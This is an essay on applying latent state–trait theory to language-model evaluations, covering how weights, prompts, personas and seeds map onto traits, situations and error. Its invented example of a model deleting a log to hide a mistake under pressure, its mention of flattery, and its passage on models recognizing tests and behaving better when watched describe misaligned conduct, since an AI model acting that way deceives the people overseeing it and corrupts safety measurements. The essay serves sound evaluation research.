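# What counts as a measurement occasion for a language model

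## What latent state–trait theory means by an occasion

Latent state–trait theory is a branch of psychometrics, the statistics of psychological tests. It splits a test score into a part that belongs to the person, a part that comes from the situation in which they took the test, and random error. Rolf Steyer and his colleagues developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Psychologists use it to estimate how much the scores on an anxiety questionnaire, for example, reflect a lasting disposition and how much they reflect a bad day.

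The same problem now comes up with language models. Researchers give a model a battery of behavioral tests, see that it flatters its users in most of them, and conclude that it has a stable disposition to flatter, or even a goal of pleasing people. But they have to decide what counts as the test-taker and where one sitting ends and the next begins, which are both obvious when a person takes the test. The split between disposition and situation depends on those decisions.

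### States, traits and error

The older theory on which all this rests is classical test theory. In it an observed score Y is the sum of a true score τ and a measurement error ε:

Y = τ + ε

One can think of the true score as the average of the answers a person would give if asked the same question many times under the same conditions, with no memory of earlier answers. The error is the difference between the person's actual answer and that average.

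When measurements are repeated under "the same conditions", classical test theory combines the effects of the person and the situation in one true score. For example, a student's answers to ten similar questions about how tense she feels an hour before an exam may agree very well and contain little error. But they reflect the exam as well as the student. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* (Nacke and Mayer, 2025) starts from the observation that nobody measures a trait in a "situational vacuum", and presents latent state–trait theory as the extension of classical test theory that takes the situation into account.

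The extension consists of four definitions. Write P for the person, S for the situation, and E(Y | …) for the expected value of the score given whatever stands after the bar. In the notation of Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, with the indices dropped, they are:

- latent state: τ = E(Y | P, S)
- latent trait: ξ = E(Y | P)
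- state residual: ζ = τ − ξ
- measurement error: ε = Y − τ

In latent state–trait theory, an observed score is Y = ξ + ζ + ε, where ξ is the latent trait, ζ is the state residual and ε is measurement error. The latent state, ξ + ζ, is the expected score for this person in this situation. The latent trait is this person's expected score averaged over the situations they may be in. The state residual is the difference between the two, and it includes both the situation's effect on everybody and its particular effect on this person. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* (Bohn, Holtmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a young adult who rates her attachment to a parent below her trait score just after an argument with that parent, and above it after a pleasant afternoon together.

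A small table makes the definitions concrete. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, an article on how to divide up variance in personality research, uses these illustrative anxiety scores for three persons in three situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
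| Mean | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

If the scores contain no error and the three situations are equally likely, every cell is a latent state and the mean at the end of each row is a latent trait. Person 1 has a trait of 6.7 and a state of 9 in Situation 3, so the state residual there is 2.3. The trait depends on which situations are included, so adding a fourth column may change all three traits even though nobody's reaction to any situation has changed.

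The decomposition Y = ξ + ζ + ε also holds for any choice of P and S. Geiser, Bishop and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, point out that, by definition, residuals and errors have a mean of zero and traits do not correlate with either. No data could contradict these properties, though data can contradict the further assumptions that a researcher adds to estimate the parts.

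### The three coefficients

Researchers usually want to know how large the parts are relative to one another, and for that they compare variances. Nacke and Mayer give the three standard coefficients:

- consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y)
- occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y)
- reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

Suppose the observed variance of an item is 10, of which 5 comes from the latent trait, 3 from the state residual and 2 from error. The consistency is then 0.5, the occasion specificity 0.3 and the reliability 0.8. Whether these values are good depends on what the item is for. A questionnaire for trait anxiety should have high consistency and low occasion specificity, and one for state anxiety should have the reverse. Both can be equally reliable, so high reliability alone is not evidence of a disposition.

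### The random experiment behind the formulas

Expected values and variances presuppose a random process. In latent state–trait theory, that process begins when a researcher draws a person from a population. The person then responds to one or more indicators (scored items or behaviors) in some situation, and the researcher records the scores. On a second occasion, the same person responds again in a different situation.

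The supplement to *A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model for Structurally Different And Interchangeable Methods* states this formally. Without the raters that its own, more complicated version adds, the set of everything that could happen is a product:

possible persons × possible situations on occasion 1 × … × possible situations on the last occasion × possible observations

A measurement occasion is one realized situation in which somebody observes the person, usually on several indicators. The definition does not refer to hours or days. Two occasions differ because the experiment draws a situation twice.

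The supplement adds an assumption of independence to turn the product into something one can estimate. Given the person and the present situation, the expected score does not depend on the situations of other occasions or on any other score. Last month's mood and the answer to the previous item can affect the expected score only through the person and the situation as they are now. Assumptions of this kind imply that errors are uncorrelated with one another and that the state residuals of different occasions are too. Any carry-over from one occasion to the next violates these assumptions.

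### Why two indicators and two occasions

Nobody observes ξ, ζ or ε. What a researcher has is a table of scores, and the parts have to come out of the way the scores vary together. Suppose a group of people answers two items, A and B, on two days. Both items measure the same trait on the same scale, the trait stays put between the days, and the situation of the day shifts both items by the same amount. With the numbers from above:

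- Var(A on day 1) = Var(ξ) + Var(ζ) + Var(ε) = 10
- Cov(A on day 1, B on day 1) = Var(ξ) + Var(ζ) = 8
- Cov(A on day 1, B on day 2) = Var(ξ) = 5

Two items answered on the same day share the trait and the situation, while items answered on different days share only the trait. Subtracting the different-day covariance from the same-day covariance therefore gives the variance of the state residual, which is 3. Subtracting the same-day covariance from an item's total variance gives the error variance, which is 2.

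Without item B, the covariance of A with itself across the two days still gives the trait variance of 5, but the remaining 5 can't be divided between situation and error. With both items but only one day, error can be separated out, but trait and situation remain combined at 8. A one-day study with excellent items can therefore have a reliability of 0.8 without showing whether it measured dispositions or the situation on that day.

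Real items are less alike than A and B, and the trait and the situation may each affect some items more strongly than others. Geiser and colleagues show that the usual models then need three indicators per occasion, or two with an added constraint, such as that the situation affects both equally.

An analysis that lumps situation effects with error can underestimate reliability. Heo and colleagues simulated two indicators over seven occasions, setting each indicator's true reliability at 0.8 and varying the occasion specificity from 0 to 0.40. They analyzed the data once with both indicators and once with their average as a single score. With both indicators, the reliability estimates were off by less than 1 percent. With the single score, the estimate was too low by about half at the largest situation effect. A hand calculation gives the same result. Averaging two indicators halves the error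 variance, so the average has a true reliability of 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. If situation variance is treated as error, only the trait variance of 0.4 counts as reliable, and the estimate falls to 0.4/0.9, or 0.444, which is half the true value.

More items do not make up for a missing second occasion. *The Label Defines the Timescale* (2026), a mathematical paper on learning from labels that average over time, shows this generally. Repeating a measurement at the same time removes the noise but leaves the transient state, which limits the improvement, whereas measurements at well-separated times average out the state too. In the running example, the mean score of ten items on one day has a consistency of 5/(5 + 3 + 0.2), about 0.61, and a thousand items would not raise it past 0.63. The same number of answers, collected as one item on each of ten days, gives 5/(5 + 0.3 + 0.2), about 0.91.

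### Whose variance?

All of these variances are calculated across a population of persons, so the coefficients describe an indicator in that population, not an individual. Var(ξ) is large when people differ in their traits, and it is zero in a population of one, however stable that person's character is.

If the item with variances of 5, 3 and 2 is given to a more uniform group, whose trait variance is 1 instead of 5, the total variance falls to 6. Consistency falls from 0.5 to 0.17, even though the people in this group are no less steady than those in the first.

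Within-subject reliability can still be computed for a single case. Nacke and Mayer define it as Var(ζ) / (Var(ζ) + Var(ε)), the share of the variation around a person's own mean that is due to situations rather than error. In the example it is 3/5, or 0.6, in both groups. It can be high even when occasion specificity is low, as they expect of a good intelligence test, on which scores differ a lot between people but little from week to week. But it contains no trait variance, so a tester who has only one language model can compute it but cannot use it to show that the model has a trait that sets it apart from others.

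### No person without a past

In the original theory, P was the person, the same on every occasion. In *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised*, Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) replaced the person with the person-at-time-t. They list four facts that a theory of measurement must account for: observations are fallible, they are always made in some situation, they always rely on a particular method, and "there is no person without a past". The formulas already included the first two, and the last led to the revision.

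The latent trait was originally defined as E(Y | P), but is now defined as E(Y | P at time t), the score expected from the person as he or she is at that time, whatever the situation. Someone who goes through a divorce or a course of therapy between two occasions has a different P at the second. As Bohn and colleagues note, a trait in this sense need not be stable, since persons may change. *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised* thus treats stability as a hypothesis rather than part of the definition of a trait. A researcher may assume that the trait at time 1 equals the trait at time 2, as in the example with items A and B, and then test whether the data fit.

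The revision also moves the boundary between person and situation. An argument with a parent this morning is part of today's situation, but a hundred such arguments over ten years are part of the person. *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects*, a later article in the same tradition, builds a model on the idea that situational effects can change a person's dispositions, which are "dynamic and malleable". No sharp line separates events that belong to the situation from those that have become part of the person. This rarely causes trouble in human research, because researchers can identify the person by their body and the occasion by its date.

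### Random and fixed situations

In the standard design, the researcher neither picks nor records the situations. People come to the session from wherever they happen to have been. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, call these random situations. The researcher chooses fixed situations in advance for their known attributes, and they are the same for every person. The distinction goes back to *Analyzing person, situation and person × situation interaction effects* (2015), which combined the two kinds in one family of models.

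The anxiety table shows why it matters whether the situations are known. Suppose the researcher sees that one person scored 9 and another scored 2, but doesn't know which situation each was in. The person who scored 9 may have taken the test in a frightening situation, may react to that situation more than others do, or both. When situations are random, the state residual combines the situation's general effect with its interaction with the person, and no analysis can separate the two. When the situations are known and everyone is tested in all of them, the bottom row of the table shows the general effect, with the mean rising from 4.3 to 7.3. The individual cells show the interaction. For example, Person 2 scores 5 in Situation 3, where the row and column means alone predict about 7.1.

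Tinhof and Mayer's own data combine fixed and random situations. They asked 425 people about their negative emotions in everyday life offline and on the internet, then repeated both sets of questions about 11 days later. Offline and online are the fixed situations, and whatever else was going on in people's lives on the two dates is random. Models for such designs give each person a separate trait for each fixed situation. Tinhof and Mayer warn that unrecorded situations are not necessarily random. If they differ systematically between two dates, the state residual mixes the effects of time with those of the situation.

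### What stays and what varies in a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The numbers that define the function are called weights. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same across all users and conversations until a developer trains the model further or replaces it.

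Everything else can differ from one run to the next. Five sources of variation matter here:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It may tell the model that it works for an airline and must not discuss competitors.
- A persona instruction tells the model to answer as a described character or with described traits, for instance as a cautious retired nurse. It often sits inside the system prompt, but a user can supply one too.
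- The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools such as web search, stores and retrieves notes, decides what to cut when the text grows too long, and determines when the model runs again and on what.
- The conversation history is all that the user and the model have written so far.
- The sampling seed is the number that fixes the random draws by which the software picks tokens.

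The first four reach the model through its context, which is everything it receives before it produces the scored output. The seed instead selects one output from those that the weights and context make possible. A score is therefore approximately a function of the weights, context and seed. If all three stay constant, the output repeats, apart from small numerical differences that arise in the hardware. No psychologist could write such a list for a person. The true score rests on a thought experiment in which someone answers the same question many times under identical conditions, with no memory of having done so. Researchers can run this experiment on a language model in an afternoon.

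Psychologists obtain occasions by letting time pass, a method that model testers lack. In one study that Nacke and Mayer reanalyze, 114 working adults reported how "glorious" or "superior" they felt at that moment, twice every weekday for two weeks, which gave 20 occasions. Nobody had to arrange 20 situations, because between questionnaires people slept, ate, and were praised or snubbed at work, and so came to each one in a new situation and, to a small degree, as a new person.

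A model's fixed weights do not change between Monday's run and Friday's. A tester who sends the same context on both days draws twice from the same probability distribution, just as if the runs were a second apart. If the scores shift over the week, the cause is a change in the context or the weights, which a tester can identify and vary deliberately. For example, the system prompt may include the date, the search tool may return newer pages, a memory feature may have inserted notes from earlier chats, or the company may have put new weights behind the old product name. A "test–retest" study that only reruns a model a month later quite possibly covers a single occasion, even though it has two dates.

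A language model has no body or calendar to determine what counts as the person and the occasion, so the tester has to decide what P and S stand for in E(Y | P, S). What takes the place of the person, called the measured unit from here on, might be the weights alone, the weights together with a persona, or even a single conversation. The effect of whatever goes into P counts toward the latent trait, the effect of whatever goes into S counts toward the state residual, and anything that varies without appearing in either becomes measurement error. Each of the five sources could go in any of the three, and because the decomposition holds by definition, the algebra can't show that an assignment is wrong. Until the tester has assigned each source to the measured unit, the occasion or error, a claim that a model's honesty score has a consistency of 0.8 could mean several incompatible things.

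## The model as the person and each context as an occasion

The most direct way to apply latent state–trait theory to language models is to treat the weights as the person P and the whole context as the situation S. The sampling seed belongs to neither, so its effects count as measurement error. The latent trait is then the expected score of one set of weights averaged over contexts, and the state residual is how much a particular context raises or lowers the expected score relative to that average.

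### The case for the weights

The weights are the only lasting influence on a model's answers. A conversation history ends with the conversation, and a company can rewrite its system prompt at any time. If "this model tends to flatter" means more than "this model flattered in these transcripts", the tendency must be in something that existed before the transcripts and will remain after them, which can only be the weights.

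By the same reasoning, anything a prompt can change is a state. We don't call a man quiet because he whispers in libraries. Similarly, a model that stops flattering when the system prompt asks for blunt criticism has responded to its situation.

There is also a practical reason to treat the model as the person. A developer releases one set of weights, and thousands of customers write system prompts for it that the developer never sees. Anyone who asks whether the release is safe wants a statement about the weights that covers prompts nobody has written yet.

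The trait is the model's average behavior across contexts. It need not hold under every prompt, and for most behaviors there may be no tendency that every prompt leaves unchanged. A model that tells the truth in 95 percent of its answers under ordinary prompts, and in 5 percent when told to lie, still has a high honesty trait if such instructions are rare.

This choice of P and S also makes three assumptions easier to meet than in human research. The trait is the same on every occasion because the weights are the same, whereas Steyer and colleagues had to treat the stability of human traits as a hypothesis. Nothing carries over between occasions if each run starts from a fresh context. A tester can also send the same context a hundred times, and the scatter among the answers is measurement error. A single item is therefore enough to separate error from the state residual, which takes at least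 two indicators in a study of people.

### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this design in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for unusual uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 answers from each model to each wording, 12,000 in all. One wording was the plain instruction. Five used well-known prompting strategies, such as giving an example, warning against generic ideas, or opening with "You are the most creative person on the planet". The other four changed only the phrasing, the format or the order of the information, or added typos.

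An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer as a measure of fluency. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

score = grand mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + remainder

The remainder is the variation among the 100 answers that one model gave to one prompt. For originality, the models accounted for about 41 percent of the variance, the prompts for 36 percent, the interaction between model and prompt for 12 percent and the remainder for 11 percent. For fluency, the models accounted for about 51 percent, the remainder for 34 percent and the prompts for 4 percent, which leaves about 11 percent for the interaction.

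With the model as the person and each prompt as an occasion, the model effect is the latent trait, the prompt effect and the interaction together are the state residual, and the remainder is measurement error. Originality has a consistency of 0.41, an occasion specificity of 0.48 and a reliability of 0.89. Fluency has a consistency of 0.51, an occasion specificity of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.66. A single count of ideas is therefore noisy, though most of its reliable part comes from the model. A single originality score has much less noise, but more than half of its reliable part comes from the prompt and its interaction with the model.

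More sampling therefore improves the consistency of fluency much more than that of originality. If a tester gives each model one randomly chosen prompt and averages 100 answers, the error nearly disappears, and the consistency of fluency rises from 0.51 to 0.77. The consistency of originality rises only from 0.41 to 0.46.

Because the prompts are fixed situations, the same for every model, we can also see how much of the state residual is a general effect. For originality, most of it is general, so a prompt that raises one model's score tends to raise the others' too. When every model gets the same single prompt, this effect moves all the scores together and does not add to the differences among them. The consistency of originality within one prompt is then about 41/64, or 0.64. A leaderboard that uses one prompt for every model can therefore rank them fairly well, even if the scores poorly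 predict how any of them will do under another prompt.

A particular model's rank can still change a lot with the prompt. Haase and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro came first or second in originality whatever the prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first with the "most creative person" instruction and fell as low as eleventh with others. That instruction also tripled the variance between models, from 0.037 with the plain request to 0.112. Grok's average over the ten prompts fits the definition of a latent trait, but it poorly predicts how Grok will score with any one of them.

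It is also unclear what the 41 percent should be attributed to. The researchers used each provider's default settings and reached the proprietary models through the providers' own services, so the "model" in their equation combines the weights with sampling settings, hidden system prompts and serving hardware. They acknowledge this and add that the remainder may reflect server load and version changes as well as true sampling noise. Strictly speaking, the measured unit for those models is a hosted product as it stood in December 2025.

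### The same model on different dates

If the weights are the person, a retest on another date should measure the same person, and if the context is also the same, it should measure that person in the same situation. Several groups have run such retests.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave seven models a set of personality questionnaires twice, five days apart, and report that no model received an update in between. They tested GPT-3 in 2022 and the other six models in 2024. They compared each model's two sets of answers item by item on 21 scales. The answers showed at least fair agreement on 17 scales for Llama 3 and 16 for GPT-4o, but on only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. On seven scales, GPT-4's two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict.

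The paper's subtitle calls this "limited temporal stability". But if the weights and the context were the same on both days, the five-day gap had no effect, and two sets of answers taken five minutes apart should disagree just as much. The questionnaire was given only once on each date, so the data can't show whether time or sampling produced the disagreement. On the present definition, it is most likely error. The low coefficients then mean that one run of a questionnaire measures GPT-4 poorly, which is a much weaker claim than saying that GPT-4's personality changes from week to week.

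A similar caution applies to comparisons with people. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models' scores varied more over repeated tests than those of human participants, and concluded that models lack the long-term stability of human personality. But people can remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, while a model that starts from a fresh context has none to repeat.

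Testing whether the date matters requires many answers on each date. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from early August to the end of October 2025, and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months. But a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles, found daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about 20 percent of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.14 between peak and trough.

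That 20 percent refers to the averages of ten answers. If the rest of the variation in those averages is sampling noise, the rhythms account for only 2 or 3 percent of the variance of single answers, and someone who asks once would not notice them. They still matter in principle, since neither the prompt nor the named version changed. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers use less computation per request during busy hours, for example by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. If so, even a version with a fixed name did not always run on quite the same weights. The evidence comes from one problem and one model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

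Other changes do not reverse. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), a study of how well models predict the properties of materials, gave GPT models identical tasks over 18 months. On 20 November 2024, OpenAI changed the service behind one of them, and that model's prediction error changed by nearly half a unit within a day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on current models once a day. A trial in July 2026 suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. In the main run, in the second half of August, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 repeatedly changed places at the top, but their scores were close enough that, with one run a day, sampling noise alone could have reordered them.

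A silent update is a problem for this definition because it replaces the person without the tester's knowledge. Suppose a hosted model flatters in 30 percent of a fixed set of contexts on Monday and in 45 percent on Friday, with enough runs to rule out chance. The score may have risen because the scaffold now inserts the day's news, which would be a change of state. Or the company may have put new weights under the old name, in which case Friday's trait belongs to a different person. When a tester follows several models, both causes produce the same pattern, in which items from the same day correlate more strongly with each other than with items from the other day. In latent state–trait models that pattern indicates a state residual, so the analysis will show high occasion specificity even if the old weights and the new ones were both perfectly steady.

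The tester can check whether the context caused the change by restoring Monday's context on Friday. If the score goes back to 30 percent, the context was responsible, and if it stays at 45 percent, the weights or the serving have changed. This requires a log of the full context, including the parts that the provider adds, which outsiders usually can't see. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* recommends that researchers report exact version names and dates. That is sensible but not sufficient, because the rhythms in GPT-4o appeared in a version with an exact name. Storing the weights on the tester's own machine removes most of the doubt about whether the weights or the serving have changed.

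### One model has no variance between persons

A statistical objection to treating the model as the person is that trait variance is zero in a population of one, so a single model has a consistency of zero however steadily it behaves. A model that refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests in every context tested gets the same consistency as one that refuses nearly all of them in some contexts and none in others. If a model's behavior never varies, total variance is also zero and consistency is undefined.

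Something similar has already happened with a related coefficient. In the study by Bodroža and colleagues, GPT-3's answers on the public self-consciousness scale were constant at both dates. The researchers could not give an agreement coefficient for this very stable result, because those coefficients require variation in the answers.

One reply is to test many models, as the creativity study did. Trait variance is then defined, and researchers can estimate how much models differ in originality. But the theory also requires the models to form a population, and they may not. Of the 12 models in the creativity study, three came from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Alibaba, which supplied the "thinking" and ordinary variants of Qwen 3 235B. Developers also build new models out of old ones and train them on each other's output, so the models in a sample tend to be related, unlike people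 drawn at random.

Filling a sample with near-copies of one model lowers the trait variance and therefore the consistency, while adding one very unusual model raises both. So a researcher can raise or lower the consistency of an honesty test by choosing which models to include, without changing any items.

Even 12 unrelated models would be too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. If trait values follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from 12 independent draws has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about half the estimate to nearly three times the estimate. For originality, with everything else held constant, the models' share of the variance could therefore be anywhere from roughly 26 to 67 percent. Haase and colleagues give a far narrower interval, 40.25 to 41.60 percent, because they resampled the answers within each combination of model and prompt. Their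 interval reflects how precisely they measured these 12 models with these ten prompts, not how much the share might change with another dozen models.

Testing many models makes most sense when someone needs to compare them. A hospital choosing among eight products can treat those eight as the population, and the consistency then measures how much of the difference in test scores would carry over to other prompts. But a regulator who wants to know whether one model has a stable disposition to deceive gains little from learning that seven others deceive more or less than that one does.

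The regulator's question has a different answer in personality psychology. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, propose that the descriptive side of a trait is a density distribution of states, a record of how often a person acts at each level of, say, talkativeness. Psychologists collect such records by asking people several times a day, for several days, how they are behaving at that moment. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study that applies the theory, counts the distribution's average and variability as part of the trait.

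*The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, a paper on a new questionnaire format, describes Fleeson's earlier studies, which found that the variance of a person's states is itself a stable characteristic of that person. The variability is therefore more than noise around the average. Two people may give the same questionnaire answer even though one is always moderately talkative and the other alternates between being silent and very talkative.

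A tester can estimate this kind of distribution from a single model by running it in a few hundred contexts, sampling repeatedly in each to estimate its expected score, and reporting the whole distribution. To check that the distribution is stable, the tester splits the contexts at random into two halves and compares the shapes. Each context needs enough runs, because with only ten, a model that flatters exactly 20 percent of the time in every context would still show rates with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and a careless reader would mistake that variation for sensitivity to context.

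This is the better answer to the single-model problem, though it doesn't produce a single coefficient. Researchers would report something like "model X flatters in 10 to 30 percent of its answers in most contexts, and in over 80 percent when the user is upset" instead of "model X has a consistency of 0.8". This is more useful, but it still doesn't describe the model's goals. Fleeson and Jayawickreme divide a trait into a descriptive part and an explanatory part, which consists of the social and cognitive mechanisms that produce the states. A battery of behavioral tests provides the descriptive part. The claim that the model flatters because it has the goal of pleasing people is about mechanisms, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

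### The average depends on the contexts

A researcher has to choose the contexts whether they report an average or a distribution, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, suppose two invented models sometimes take a forbidden action, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake. Some contexts are neutral, and others put the model under pressure with a deadline and a threat to replace it. The first two columns of numbers give the rate of the forbidden action in each kind of context, and the last two give the average rate for two mixes of the contexts.

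| | Neutral | Pressured | 90% neutral, 10% pressured | 50% neutral, 50% pressured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Model Y | 10% | 20% | 11% | 15% |

X has the lower latent trait in the first mix and looks safer, but in the second it takes the forbidden action twice as often as Y. More runs would confirm both rankings, because each is based on the correct latent traits for its own set of contexts. When one context in six is pressured, both models score 11.7 percent and differ only in their distributions.

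The creativity study's results depend on its choice of contexts in the same way. Haase and colleagues report that the four minor rewordings gave about the same originality as the plain request, so the 36 percent explained by prompts comes mainly from a few of the strategic ones. If the study had used ten minor rewordings instead, the prompts would have explained very little, and originality would have looked like a trait of the models.

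An obvious remedy is to sample test contexts in the proportions in which they occur in real use. With people, this roughly happens on its own, because they come to each session from their everyday situations. The first session can be an exception, though. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* points out that it often differs systematically from later ones because participants have to get used to the procedure. A model tester has to choose the mix of contexts deliberately. The right proportions differ between a tutoring service and a coding agent, and the contexts that matter most for safety may be so rare that a representative sample contains none.

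Models can also recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so 0.83 may well understate what current models can do.

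Recognizing a test affects the measurement only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose model X recognizes 80 percent of pressured tests and takes the forbidden action in only 15 percent of those, but still takes it in 60 percent of the rest. Its measured rate under pressure is then 24 percent, and its average in the evenly split mix falls from 31 to 13 percent, just below model Y's 15. The analysis can't detect this if every occasion in the battery looks like a test, because the effect of looking like a test is then the same on all of them and is counted as part of the latent trait. Adding more occasions of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

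### One trait per situation

Models for fixed situations avoid the averaging. *Analyzing person, situation and person × situation interaction effects* notes that models with only random situations implicitly assume that traits generalize perfectly from one situation to another. The alternative is to choose two or more fixed situations and to observe everyone on at least two occasions within each. In the notation of Tinhof and Mayer, the score on item i, on occasion t, in fixed situation s is

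Y = α + λ·T + δ·O + ε

where T is the person's trait in situation s, O is the deviation on that particular occasion, ε is error, and α, λ and δ are constants that belong to the item and the situation. Each person now has as many traits as there are fixed situations. The correlation between the traits is something to estimate, and its square is the share of trait variance that the situations have in common.

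In their study of 425 people, who described their negative emotions offline and online, this share was 69 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83. The other 31 percent was specific to the situation. People also reported less negative emotion online, 3.22 against 3.64 on a five-point scale. Someone's offline trait therefore predicts their online trait well but not fully, and averaging the two settings would have hidden the difference.

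For the invented models, "neutral" and "pressured" are the fixed situations, and the concrete prompts within each are the random ones. Model X has a trait of 2 percent in neutral contexts and 60 percent under pressure, and model Y has 10 and 20 percent. Calculating these traits doesn't require choosing a mix of neutral and pressured contexts. A tester who suspects that models behave differently in tests can add two more fixed situations, contexts that look like tests and contexts that look like ordinary use, and check how well behavior in the first predicts behavior in the second. Someone still has to decide which situations should have their own trait, and the result for "pressured" is still an average over the prompts the tester wrote.

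Each trait can be measured in a single model, but the correlation between them requires a population of models. With two models, the correlation is always +1 or −1 unless they tie. With 12 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.83 would have a confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.95, so the traits could share anywhere from 24 to 90 percent of their variance. Tinhof and Mayer advise samples of 300 to 500 for the full version of their model, and nobody has 300 unrelated language models. Even without the correlation, a customer who knows how often its own users put a model under pressure can use the 2 and 60 percent figures to calculate the average that applies to it.

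## The persona or the single conversation as the person

Variance estimates need many persons, and nobody has 300 unrelated language models. But anyone can write 300 persona instructions for one model in a few days, and the model can hold 300 conversations in an hour. If each persona or conversation counts as a person, one set of weights can supply as many persons as the estimates need. The measured unit can be either a model acting under a persona instruction, with each conversation as an occasion, or a single conversation, with each turn as an occasion.

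### The case for the persona

An airline's customers interact with the model only through the airline's assistant, which has a name, a manner and a set of instructions. The airline wants this character to stay the same from day to day, whether a customer demands a refund or wants a window seat. If the airline asks whether its assistant is patient, it is asking about the weights and the persona together, and the customers and their requests are the situations.

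Developers also aim for a persona when they train a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of an AI system could count as minds, explains that a model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character after its initial training, and that later training concentrates it on one of them, the helpful assistant. One of the paper's candidates for a mind is a persona within a model, which would be the same mind in every conversation where that persona is active.

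They think the main objection to this candidate is that no memory or belief passes from one conversation to the next. For a tester this is an advantage, because nothing from one measurement occasion carries over to the next.

### Gandalf after a chat about chess

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, ran this design on 21 models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Those models are several generations old, so the results are now of historical interest, but the method is still good.

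The researchers told each model to be one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 well-known people, such as Nelson Mandela and Marilyn Monroe. A second copy of the same model played a human user. It opened the conversation by asking for a joke, a shared poem, a grammar check or an explanation of the significance of the Battle of Hastings, or by making the first move in chess. After three more messages, the researchers inserted an item from a 40-item questionnaire on personal values. Each item describes somebody, such as a man who finds it important to live in secure surroundings, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person. The answers give scores on ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition.

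The researchers asked each item in its own copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. They ran the whole procedure with five seeds, for a total of 50,000 to 60,000 questions per model for each set of characters.

Psychologists who study the stability of values compare the same people at two ages. Kovač and colleagues compared the same characters after two topics of conversation, using two measures from that research. Rank-order stability is high if the characters keep their order on a value, so that a character who is more benevolent than the others after one topic is still more benevolent after another. Ipsative stability is high if a character keeps the order of its own values, for example always placing benevolence above power.

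The two can come apart completely, as these invented scores show:

| | Benevolence after grammar | Power after grammar | Benevolence after chess | Power after chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Frodo | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Gandalf and Frodo both place benevolence above power after the grammar check and after the chess game, so ipsative stability is perfect. But Gandalf scores higher than Frodo on both values after the grammar check and lower on both after the chess game, so rank-order stability is as low as it can be.

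Rank-order stability is close to a consistency coefficient. A topic that shifts all characters equally doesn't change their order, so the correlation between two topics is roughly the share of the variance within a topic that comes from the characters' traits. For the Tolkien characters, a version of Mixtral had the highest stability, at 0.43. The remaining 57 percent of the variance comes from measurement error and from individual characters' reactions to particular topics. The two versions of GPT-3.5 reached 0.20 and 0.15, and most Llama 2 models were lower still.

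In two long-term studies of people used for comparison, rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, both higher than any model achieved with either set of characters. Ipsative stability, which was measured in the models without persona instructions, was 0.84 for the same version of Mixtral, higher than the 0.66 and 0.59 in the two human studies.

The comparison favors the models, because eight years of early adulthood should change someone's values more than a chat about chess. Kovač and colleagues therefore conclude only that a model is less stable than people when it scores below them. A higher score is very little evidence that a model is more stable.

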